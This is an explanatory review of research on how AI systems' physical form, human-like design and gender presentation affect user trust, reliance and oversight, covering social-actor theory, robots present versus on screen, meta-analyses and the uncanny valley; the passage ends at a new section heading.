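# How the physical form and gender presentation of AI systems affect human trust and oversight

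## What do form, gender presentation, trust and oversight mean, and how are they measured?

People encounter artificial intelligence (AI) as text in a chat window, a voice from a speaker, an animated figure on a screen or a robot in the same room. Designers choose the form and often add a name, a manner of speaking and an apparent gender. Since the early 1990s, psychologists, communication scholars and engineers have run experiments on how such choices affect whether users believe the machine, take its advice, follow its instructions or treat it fairly. Most of this work belongs to the neighbouring fields of human–computer interaction and human–robot interaction.

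The subject matters for safety because many uses of AI rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. A pleasant face or voice may make that person more willing to use the system but less likely to question it. Testing this requires separate terms for things that people often confuse in everyday speech.

### Form, human likeness and gender

Embodiment is the form in which a system appears to people. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known text system, although it can also speak. Amazon's Alexa is a voice assistant. Avatars are on-screen figures, such as the "AI virtual human", a computer-generated person with a human-like appearance, speech and displays of emotion. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) examined how older people respond to such figures and whether they intend to buy. A humanoid is a robot with a broadly human body. The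 G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, has two arms and walks on two legs, but has a blank visor instead of a face.

Roboticists often use "embodiment" to mean only a physical body. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of whether a physical body measurably changes how social interactions go and how people perceive them. Physical presence is a narrower term that means being in the same room as the user rather than on a screen. An on-screen character can give people a sense of company without being physically present.

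Human likeness needs two terms, one for a designer's choices and one for a user's reactions. Anthropomorphic design means the human-like features that a designer gives a system, such as a face, a name, gestures or conversational speech. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to a system, whether or not anyone designed it to invite this. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that researchers regularly confuse the two. They give the example of a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One observer may conclude that the robot is frightened, another may see the same design and conclude that it is being polite, and an engineer may attribute nothing human to it.

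How human a machine looks can also differ from how many human qualities people attribute to it. People sometimes attribute intentions to a computer that doesn't look human, and a robot carefully designed to look human may leave them indifferent or uneasy. The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that liking rises with human likeness, then drops when a machine looks almost but not quite human. The ABOT database measures appearance by scoring real robots on 16 human-like features, such as skin, arms and legs. Questionnaires measure what people attribute to a machine, but Phillips and de Visser point out that the anthropomorphism scale in a common one, the Godspeed series, mixes questions about attribution with questions about appearance. A high score on that scale may mean only that the robot looks human.

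Text alone can have human-like features. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, including apologies, expressions of sympathy and references to its own thinking. They chose half of the 2,000 logged replies because they contained words such as "I" and "you", so the study cannot show how common each behaviour is.

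Gender presentation means the cues (voice, name, face, body shape or label) that lead users to see a system as feminine, masculine or neither. Experimenters usually change one cue and hold the rest constant, as in the studies of gendered computer voices that began in the 1990s. They then ask participants which gender they perceived, because a cue that nobody noticed cannot explain a result.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

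Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. This follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should treat trust as an attitude. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it, for example with a 12-item questionnaire whose answers they combine into a score.

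Reliance is observable behaviour in which a person acts on a system's advice or leaves a task to it. For yes-or-no questions, researchers measure the share of advice that a person follows. For estimates, they often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first guess towards the adviser's figure, divided by the full distance between the two. Someone who first prices a house at 200,000, learns that the adviser's figure is 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

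Confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behavior, can make findings seem to disagree when they don't. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on whether explanations make people trust an algorithm. Lai and Tan counted how often participants accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and reported that some explanations raised trust. Cheng and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm, and found no change in trust. These results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

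The trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system, even within one study. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others, yet were equally likely to rely on all of them. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task. For example, someone with no time to do the work by hand may rely on a system they distrust.

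Robot researchers sometimes also measure bodily signals such as heart rate or eye movements, though these are hard to interpret. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) combined a 14-item questionnaire, repeated throughout the session, with a behavioural check of whether participants would give the robot the task again. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched building materials or counted bricks in a storage area. Trust rose after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. When the robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust recovered by 44% in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

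If an apology restores people's trust in a robot but its faulty sensor hasn't been fixed, they may trust the robot more than its reliability warrants. This is called overtrust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. We therefore can't tell whether a trust score is good or bad without knowing how well the system works.

### Oversight and the worked example

Oversight consists of noticing a system's errors, overruling its advice, refusing its instructions, and switching it off when needed. Experimenters can test whether people notice errors by planting mistakes and counting how many people report them. They measure overruling by how much wrong advice people reject, and refusal by how many people decline an instruction and how soon. They also record whether people switch the system off and how long they hesitate.

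A person can be good at one part of oversight and bad at another. A user may notice a mistake and go along with it anyway, or reject several bad answers without considering turning the system off. When a participant in an advice experiment accepts a wrong answer, the experimenter may not know whether the participant missed the error or saw it and deferred.

A two-step procedure narrows that gap. Participants answer alone, see the advice, and then may change their answer, so someone who abandons a right answer has at least seen that the advice differed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this procedure in 20 of them. It supports two useful measures. "Relative AI reliance" measures whether people switch to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. "Relative self-reliance" measures whether they keep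 their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

A single score is not enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI adviser answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user follows 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The designer then gives the adviser a friendlier face, and both rates rise by ten percentage points.

| Outcome in 100 cases | Original design | Friendlier face |
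|---|---:|---:|
| User follows right advice | 72 | 80 |
| User rejects right advice | 8 | 0 |
| User rejects wrong advice | 8 | 6 |
| User follows wrong advice | 12 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 86 |

The user's score rises from 80 to 86, but the user now accepts 14 of the adviser's errors instead of 12. More trust can improve results while weakening oversight because right advice is more common than wrong advice. If the adviser is right in a share *p* of cases, and a design change raises the rate at which users follow advice, right or wrong, by *d*, correct decisions change by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d*, or (2*p* − 1)*d*. This is positive whenever the adviser is right more than half the time, but the errors that users accept also rise, by (1 − *p*)*d*.

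The new face prevents eight needless rejections of good advice but adds two accepted errors, so it does net harm if an accepted error is more than four times as harmful as a needless rejection. That is unlikely for film recommendations but easy to imagine for drug doses.

Real users can behave in much this way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of breaking down the advice of an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Between the first and last conditions, the share of all trials in which participants followed right advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0% (from about 68% to 77% of the right advice given). The share in which they followed wrong advice rose from 14.1% to 16.1% (from about 56% to 64% of the wrong advice given). Correct decisions rose from 61.7% to 66.9% of trials. These changes are almost exactly what would be expected if participants had agreed with the AI more often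 whether it was right or wrong, although the drop in successful overruling was not statistically significant. The experiment did not vary a face or a voice, so it supports the arithmetic but not the claim that friendliness makes people agree more often.

Other kinds of help produce a different pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two best candidate answers to low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that researchers report responses to correct and incorrect output separately. In one of that paper's experiments, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction raised participants'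 confidence but not their accuracy, which shows why researchers can't rely on users' impressions instead.

The overall reliance rate is also a poor measure of how well people check an AI's advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows two-thirds of its advice. Every decision is correct if the person rejects exactly the wrong advice, but only a third are correct if the person rejects only right advice. As reliance approaches 100%, accuracy approaches the AI's own, until the human check adds nothing.

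### Why people respond socially to machines

A machine's face or voice can affect trust and oversight only if people treat computers as more than instruments. The best-known argument that they do is the "computers are social actors" thesis, which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves developed at Stanford University in the 1990s. In a paper on whether people treat computers as teammates, Nass and colleagues make the broad claim that the social rules people follow with each other also apply to their dealings with computers. Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history only living creatures, above all other people, behaved socially, so the brain had no reason to develop a separate response to machines that do so. On this account, people respond socially to computers automatically, even if they don't believe the computer has feelings, and experience should not stop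 them from doing so.

The thesis rests partly on a 1994 experiment about politeness. People tend to give kinder opinions of someone when that person is the one asking. Participants took a short lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. They rated its performance either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, apparently because the first group was being polite to the computer.

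*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original script and found no effect, with both groups giving an average rating of 5.7. The new sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them, and that desktop computers are no longer new. Earlier studies fit this explanation only loosely. Some found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to Alexa, but another found none to a text chatbot in 2003, when few people were used to chatbots.

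Heyselaar also notes that the thesis could still be right, because present-day participants may assume that all computers share data over a network and so may have been polite to both machines. The ratings cannot rule this out, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994. Still, it is now up to supporters of the thesis to show that it holds. The original claim was that everybody responds this way at all times, and a single well-powered study that fails to find the effect is enough to put that in doubt, even if people may still respond this way to newer devices.

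Researchers have reacted in different ways. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still predicts the effect with chatbots built on large language models, arguing that they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised version of the thesis, in which people with long experience of machines develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people. *One size fits all?* (2026) is more sceptical because, in a task that measures small acts of consideration, participants treated robots less considerately than people, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots.

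The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose a theory that predicts such variation in *On seeing human*, tracing anthropomorphism to three factors. The first is knowledge of humans. People know most about themselves and other people, so they reason from that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, and a face or a voice brings it to mind more readily. The second is the need to predict how things will behave. An erratic machine is easier to deal with if people suppose that it wants something. The third is the need for company, which people who lack human contact look for elsewhere.

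*Are you looking at me*, an article from Chicago Booth, where Epley teaches, reports that lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner. This finding is a correlation, and although researchers made participants feel lonely in follow-up experiments, those experiments concerned animals and supernatural beings, not machines. In another study, people anthropomorphised gadgets more when the gadgets behaved unpredictably. In this theory, anthropomorphism therefore depends partly on the user and the situation. Two people can form different ideas of what the same robot is, and an unreliable machine may seem more like a person because of its faults.

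### Study types and the comparison with human partners

How strongly people respond also depends on how researchers stage the encounter. In a written scenario, participants read about a machine and say what they would think or do. This is cheap and gives researchers close control, but the answers concern imagined behaviour. A video adds movement and sound, but viewers still risk nothing. In a live study, participants meet the robot in person and researchers can record what they do, though usually with fewer people and in a laboratory. Some live studies use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers test abilities that robots do not yet have, but the robot may seem more capable than any real autonomous robot.

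To combine studies that use different questionnaires and tasks, researchers convert the results to a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For one version, Hedges' *g*, researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The broadest test of whether people treat machines like people is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. It reviewed 162 studies and pooled 468 effects from 146 of them. Each study compared responses to an artificial partner and a human partner who performed equally well in the same task. Some of the "human" partners were programs that participants took for people. A negative figure means that participants showed less of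 the measured response to the artificial partner.

| Response to the partner | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief that it acts intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
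| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Trust in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

These figures contradict the strong form of the social-actors thesis. People shared less with machines and felt less guilt towards them, but they were about as willing to rely on a machine or take a risk on it as they were with a person. They were this willing even though they rated artificial partners as less competent than human partners who performed equally well. A researcher who had only the competence ratings would have predicted less reliance.

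Appearance accounts for part of the gap in ratings. People rated artificial partners as less competent than human ones when the two looked different (−0.61), but not significantly so when they looked the same (−0.17). The type of study also mattered. In written scenarios, people rated machines well below humans on relational qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to a customer's needs (−0.71), but in real-time encounters there was almost no difference (0.08). The scenario figure comes from only five studies, which may have measured different qualities from the live ones, so the contrast may not be due to the method alone.

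The evidence favours "no difference" between trust in machines and trust in people by about 13 to 1 in behavioural measures, but by less than 3 to 1 in questionnaires, which leaves room for a modest gap. Results also varied considerably between studies, so people may trust machines more or less than people in some settings even though the average difference is near zero. The behavioural measures include risks taken in economic games, and equal trust in a partner is weak evidence of whether users catch that partner's mistakes. Most of the studies recorded a single interaction in a laboratory or online. The machines mostly ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or were controlled by a hidden operator, and no study of generative AI met Zhou and colleagues' inclusion criteria.

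## Does a robot in the room win more trust than the same agent on a screen?

In some experiments, people were more willing to do things for a robot in the room than for the same robot on a screen, but in others they trusted both equally. Part of the confusion comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that a robot's body matters, so people respond differently to a machine with a head and arms than to an animated character, and the second is that physical presence matters, so they respond differently to a robot beside them than to one on a screen.

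Which claim an experiment tests depends on what it compares. Comparing a robot in the room with a live video of the same robot tests the effect of physical presence, because the body stays the same. Comparing that video with an animated character tests the effect of the body, because both agents are on a screen. Comparing a robot in the room with an animated character changes both presence and body, so any difference in how people respond could come from either or both.

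### The request to throw books away

In 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues tested the effect of physical presence by asking people to move books with a humanoid robot. Some participants were in the room with the robot, while others saw it over a live video feed. Separate tasks tested whether people greeted the robot, cooperated with it, trusted it and gave it personal space. At one point the robot made the odd request that participants throw books into the trash.

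People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on a screen. When an odd request gave people a reason to hesitate, those who shared a room with the robot were more likely to carry it out. They also kept a greater distance from the robot and rated the interaction more positively overall in questionnaires.

The difference remained when Bainbridge and colleagues added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clear. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because people watching a flat picture were unsure whether the robot really meant the trash can. The result for personal space is less informative, since nobody needs to step around a robot on a screen.

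The experiment shows that the robot's presence changed what people did, but not why. Participants may have trusted the robot to have a good reason, or they may have found it awkward to refuse a robot that was standing there. Some may have assumed that the experimenters had planned the request and that the books were worthless.

In their review, Deng and colleagues list this result as one where a physical robot improved task performance. It looks less like an improvement for oversight, because a person who throws away good books when a robot tells them to has missed a chance to question the instruction. A finding that favours physical robots in a review may therefore be a reason for caution in a hospital or a factory.

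### Why Li concluded that presence is what counts

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and recorded the direction of each effect. Robots in the room were more persuasive and were viewed more positively than robots on a screen, whether the screen showed a video of the same robot or an animated version of it. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, give Li's tally as 39 effects, with 79% favouring physically present robots and 10% favouring the alternative.

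People did not respond differently to a robot and an animated character when both appeared on a screen. If having a body were enough to make a difference, the filmed robot should have had some advantage over the cartoon. Li therefore attributed the advantage of robots in the room to their presence.

| | In the room | On a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body | Physical robot | Video of the robot |
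| No robot body | No direct equivalent | Animated character |

The table shows a gap in this reasoning. An animated character needs a display, so the survey could not test presence without a body. Perhaps a body matters only when it is close enough to touch, in which case neither presence nor a body is enough alone. Li's evidence still supports the conclusion that a designer gains little by filming a real robot instead of drawing one.

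The review by Deng and colleagues also favoured physical robots. They classed the results of 63.1% of the studies as solely positive for physical embodiment and 4.6% as solely negative, with the rest mixed or neutral. Of the 57 studies that measured how people perceived the agent, 43 favoured the physical robot. For task performance, 37 results favoured it, 12 were neutral and 3 were unfavourable. The alternatives included virtual characters and agents with no visible form, so these results support physical robots overall but don't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being in the room.

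### What changes when researchers pool the numbers

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 34 studies that each compared a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It averages the size of the effects, rather than counting results for and against, on three outcomes: anthropomorphism, social presence (the sense of dealing with a real social actor) and engagement, which studies measured through questionnaires or behaviour such as gaze and time spent interacting.

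Each effect is a correlation, *r*, which is zero when the robot's presence makes no difference. Judging by the results' labels, a negative *r* means people responded less strongly to the robot that was not physically there.

| Outcome | Average *r* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropomorphism | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 11 |
| Social presence | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 9 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 9 |

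None of the averages differs significantly from zero, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that on-screen and virtual robots are workable substitutes in research. That conclusion is fair for anthropomorphism, where the average is close to zero and the interval is fairly narrow, but too strong for engagement. With two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to a standardised difference *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). The average for engagement then corresponds to a difference of about 0.39, and the far end of its interval to about 0.90, which is a large effect. The engagement data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a large advantage for the robot in the room.

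These figures don't flatly contradict Li's survey, because none of the three outcomes is trust or compliance. Esterwood and colleagues chose them partly because earlier research links them to trust, but that link doesn't make them substitutes for measuring trust itself. A participant could find a filmed robot just as human as one in the room and still be less likely to throw away a book at its request. The conflict is over social presence and engagement, where earlier reviews judged physical robots superior but the pooled figures do not confirm it.

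Physical presence may also affect people's ratings and behaviour differently. Esterwood and colleagues discuss a 2022 meta-analysis on the effects of human-like robot design, in which Roesler and colleagues compared depicted robots with physically embodied ones. Physical embodiment led to stronger results on objective measures but not on subjective ones. If this holds generally, studies that use pictures of robots will tend to underestimate how much the real machines would affect behaviour.

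Esterwood and colleagues looked for the same pattern in engagement and did not find it. For the five studies with objective measures, the average correlation was −0.17, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.26, which is too wide to confirm the pattern or rule it out.

### Four explanations for the mixed record

The older reviews look more decisive partly because they count results. A count shows how often physical robots came out ahead, but not by how much. Suppose the true advantage of a robot in the room is a standardised difference of 0.2, which is small, and every study puts 20 people in each of two groups. Even with chance variation, the physical robot would come out ahead in about 74% of the studies, although only about one in ten would find a statistically significant difference. A tally like Li's can therefore look overwhelming when the typical effect is modest.

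An average across pooled studies can hide real effects under particular conditions. In the 2025 meta-analysis, between 64% and 79% of the variation among studies was more than chance would explain. Presence probably matters in some of those settings and not in others. Esterwood and colleagues found that the type of substitute, a screen or virtual reality, did not account for the variation.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The engagement studies had 41 participants on average. With two groups, a study of that size can reliably detect a standardised difference of about 0.9, but would usually miss a moderate one. Small studies that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. The meta-analysis found little sign that journals had favoured positive results, but tests for this are weak with only nine to eleven studies.

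The task also explains some of the variation. Deng and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Segura and colleagues in which participants could choose between a robot companion and a virtual version of it. They chose the robot more often and found it less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect this preference. Deng and colleagues conclude that a physical robot helps where rapport matters, as with a companion in the home. A screen should be enough for an information kiosk, or where users have to reveal personal details.

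In an experiment by Lebrun and colleagues, people accepted a human's offer more often in person than on screen, but accepted a robot's offer equally often either way. The human or robot offered participants either a cookie or a cookie and two dollars. In-person participants met the agent, while online participants saw its photograph. Adding money made people less likely to accept the offer from either one, apparently because they suspected a catch.

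This result counts against a general rule that presence makes a robot more persuasive, but the two settings differed in more than the robot's presence. The online participants had no real cookie in front of them and came from a different group of people. A still photograph is also a poorer substitute for a robot than the live video that Bainbridge and colleagues used.

Sceptics of physical robots might most naturally attribute any extra trust in them to novelty. Few people have a robot at home, so a first meeting may hold their attention more than a tenth would. Deng and colleagues likewise expect the first impression made by a robot's design to matter less as users learn what the robot can do. This is hard to check because nearly all of the studies they reviewed involved short encounters.

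The longer studies don't show the decline in trust we would expect if novelty alone explained it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, describes a study by van Maris and colleagues that found no significant difference in trust ratings between a robot and its virtual counterpart. But participants tended to trust the robot more in later sessions. An ordinary explanation is that people have some reason to trust any system more after using it without mishap.

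### Robots that run on language models

Most of the studies in these reviews used robots with scripted speech or a hidden operator. Large language models now let a robot hold an open conversation. They also make it possible to compare robots with screens more fairly, because the same model can supply the words for a chat window, a speaker and a robot.

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. Each of the 32 participants typed to it, spoke with it through a humanoid robot called Pepper, and spoke with it while Pepper was hidden behind a screen. The hidden robot is close to the empty box in Li's comparison, because participants could hear the robot in the room but not see it.

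Participants rated the text, voice-only and robot versions about equally for likeability, intelligence and human likeness. They were more satisfied with text than with voice alone, and marginally more satisfied than with the robot. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the spoken versions mishearing or interrupting people. The study had no trust questionnaire, and with eight people per task it could easily have missed moderate differences.

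The interviews help explain why the task matters. People who were learning to make a drink or haggling over a price tended to prefer the visible robot because it left their hands free and its head and arm movements showed when it had finished speaking. When choosing items for a trip or writing a story, people preferred text, which they could reread and answer at their own pace.

Some participants felt that Pepper was watching them. One wanted to impress it. Another felt pressured to reply by its gaze, gave hasty answers during the story task, and reported thinking more when using text. If a robot's gaze makes people rush, it could make them more compliant without making them more trusting, which could also explain the trash-can result. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and the remarks come from a few people.

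In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) had 26 students do daily therapy exercises at home for two weeks, 14 with a small crocheted robot called Blossom and 12 with a chatbot. GPT-3.5 generated the conversation in both conditions. Trained annotators coded how often each student revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions.

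In the robot group, the share of replies with such intimate content rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last, while in the chatbot group it fell from 20% to 12%. The share of replies showing active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. This is some of the clearest evidence that novelty doesn't fully explain the difference, at least over two weeks.

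Confiding in a machine exposes the user to some risk, but it is not the same as trusting the machine's advice. The robot's body also may not have been responsible for the result. Blossom read the model's messages aloud, so the robot condition added a voice as well as a body. The researchers also helped set up the robot in each student's home. A chatbot with the same voice would have been a better comparison.

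People may be more open with a robot without benefiting more from the therapy exercises it delivers. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024) compared a robot, a chatbot and a worksheet over 15 days with 38 students. Psychological distress fell significantly with both the robot and the worksheet. The robot did have a short-term advantage, as anxiety dropped between the start and end of a session on more days than with the chatbot or the worksheet.

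Adding a visible figure on a screen may not increase trust. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports average trust of 7.5 out of 10 for a voice-only support agent and 7.05 when a virtual human accompanied the voice. The difference is small compared with the spread of individual ratings, so it does not show that the figure reduced trust, but it also provides no evidence that the figure increased it.

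Trust can even be lower in a physical setting. In Frederiksen (2026), *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, 20 people repaired a box of wires with spoken guidance from a language-model system, and 95% of the repairs succeeded. Their ratings of trust and competence were still significantly lower than in an earlier online study, where people had connected virtual wires. The "robot" in the physical study was an animated face on a laptop, so only the task had become physical. Handling real clips and wires is more trouble than clicking on them, so the harder task may have lowered the ratings in a way that could be mistaken for an effect of the robot. The two studies also had different participants.

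Physical presence may also change what people base their trust on. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared people's accounts of working with a robot in the real world and in a virtual one. People who worked with it in the real world based their trust on its physical presence and on watching it directly, and they played down its autonomy. People who worked with it virtually judged it by its results and described it as supportive.

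Trust based on a robot's results is more likely to match its reliability, because being in the same room as a robot doesn't show how often it is right. Watching it closely can still reveal faults that a summary of results would hide. The real-world version was more physically tiring and put people under more time pressure, which may have given them less opportunity to track the robot's performance.

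## Does a more human-like design raise trust?

Designers can make AI systems seem more human by giving a robot a face, a chatbot a first name or a speaker a more natural voice. In experiments, people generally report more trust in robots with such features. In several recent experiments with chatbots and voice assistants, similar features made the system seem more human but did not make people trust it more.

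### The average effect for robots

In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis of human-like robot design that pooled 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The robots were made human-like through their appearance, speech or movement, or through the way researchers described them. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), which reviews this work, describes the average benefit as medium-sized, both overall and for trust.

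Roesler and colleagues found that human-like design improved people's perceptions of robots, as well as their attitudes, feelings and behaviour towards them. But they found no evidence that it improved perceived safety or performance in joint tasks, according to TU Berlin's press release *Friend or Tool?* (2021). People may therefore find a robot more intelligent and likeable without working better with it.

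The setting made a large difference. Human-like features helped consistently in social settings such as care and education, where the robot is a partner in conversation. Results were mixed in settings such as industry, where people use robots as tools. Roesler suggests that a human-like design can disguise an industrial robot's role as a tool and so reduce trust in it, and the group's earlier experiments had found such negative effects. Someone working beside a robot arm needs to know where it will move next, which a smiling face doesn't show. Features that serve the task did better, such as eye movements that show what the robot is processing.

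A later meta-analysis by Xu, Chen and You (2023), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, found a smaller average effect. It pooled 44 effects on trust from studies with 4,147 participants. Social cues had a small effect overall, but changes to a robot's face or movements had medium to large effects. The average across all human-like features is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular feature will do.

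In an experiment by Hinds and colleagues, participants felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. Xu and colleagues cite this as a sign of greater trust, but it could equally be a cause for concern, since people who feel less responsible have less reason to check the robot's work.

A more human-like design may also raise the trust people report without changing what they do. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which Kulms and Kopp presented an adviser as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Participants tended to report more trust when the adviser looked more human, but whether they actually trusted its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

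### The uncanny valley

The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts that people will like a machine less when it looks almost human, so adding more human likeness may not always help. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the hypothesis in 1970, based on personal experience and conjecture. He expected liking to recover once nobody could tell robots from people. He also expected movement to deepen the drop, making a moving android more disturbing than a still one.

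Researchers have suggested that the drop may occur because a nearly human face reminds people of illness or death, or leaves them unsure whether they are looking at a person or a thing. According to Alipour and colleagues, the best-supported explanation is a mismatch between features, such as artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, a mismatch between voice and face also made people less willing to tell a computer character private information, whether a human voice came from a machine-like face or the reverse.

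Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, tested the shape of the curve with 131 evaluations of real robots from 49 studies, which had 3,556 participants in total. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire to measure both human likeness and likeability. A straight line can't show a valley, so they fitted a cubic equation, the simplest polynomial that can change direction twice:

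likeability = *a* + *bH* + *cH*² + *dH*³

Likeability rose with *H*, the robot's rating for human likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale. The data showed no drop, but included too few highly human-like robots to rule one out. The median rating for human likeness was 2.61 on the five-point scale, and almost no average ratings were above 3.5, so even the levelling off is based on very few robots. A third of the evaluations concerned a single model, the small white humanoid NAO.

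Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject Mori's main claim. Their results count against the prediction about movement, although only 19 of the evaluations were of still robots. Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but no more or less likeable, and movement did not change the shape of the curve. Human likeness explained just 5% of the variation in likeability between samples, so how much people like a robot depends mostly on other things.

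People may dislike a robot and still trust it to do its job, so the effect on trust has to be tested separately. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley that also measured trust or something close to it, such as perceived competence or willingness to follow advice. Of these, 41 tested the link between uncanniness and trust or these related measures. In 17 studies uncanniness had a direct effect, in 24 the effect was indirect or depended on other conditions, and in 10 there was no effect. The numbers add up to more than 41 because ten studies fall into two groups.

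The best evidence for a direct effect comes from a 2016 series of experiments in which Mathur and Reichling showed people photographs of robot faces ranging from mechanical to almost human. In an investment game, participants decided how much of 100 virtual dollars to entrust to each robot. The amounts followed much the same curve as likeability, with less money going to faces in the uncanny valley. The pattern reappeared with digitally composed faces.

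Other studies suggest that the drop depends on the viewer's age and the robot's job. Tu and colleagues asked 255 people to rate robot faces. Young and middle-aged adults found nearly human faces less trustworthy, but among people aged 60 and over, trust rose with human likeness. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly human-like robots and described each as a hotel clerk or a tutor. Trust dipped in both roles, but less for tutors, perhaps because people cared more about a tutor's expertise than its looks.

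An eerie appearance may also matter less once people have something else to judge by. Dai and MacDorman had 441 people consult a virtual doctor. A three-dimensional animation was eerier than a cartoon or a real person, but this did not make people less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The doctor's bedside manner did affect how inclined they were to follow it. In a study by Paetzel and Castellano, 48 people felt less uneasy about a robot with a strange face after it had introduced itself, and thought it more competent after playing a game with it.

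These findings support only the narrow conclusion that a nearly human face can lower trust at first sight. Alipour and colleagues generally included a study only if it had evidence of an uncanny response, so their count can't show how often the uncanny valley occurs. They also accepted each paper's own interpretation of its results. Of the 53 studies, 46 relied entirely on what people said, and none measured trust through behaviour in a live interaction. In an investment game that uses photographs, people have only a face to judge, so appearance should matter most there.

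### Human-like chatbots across cultures

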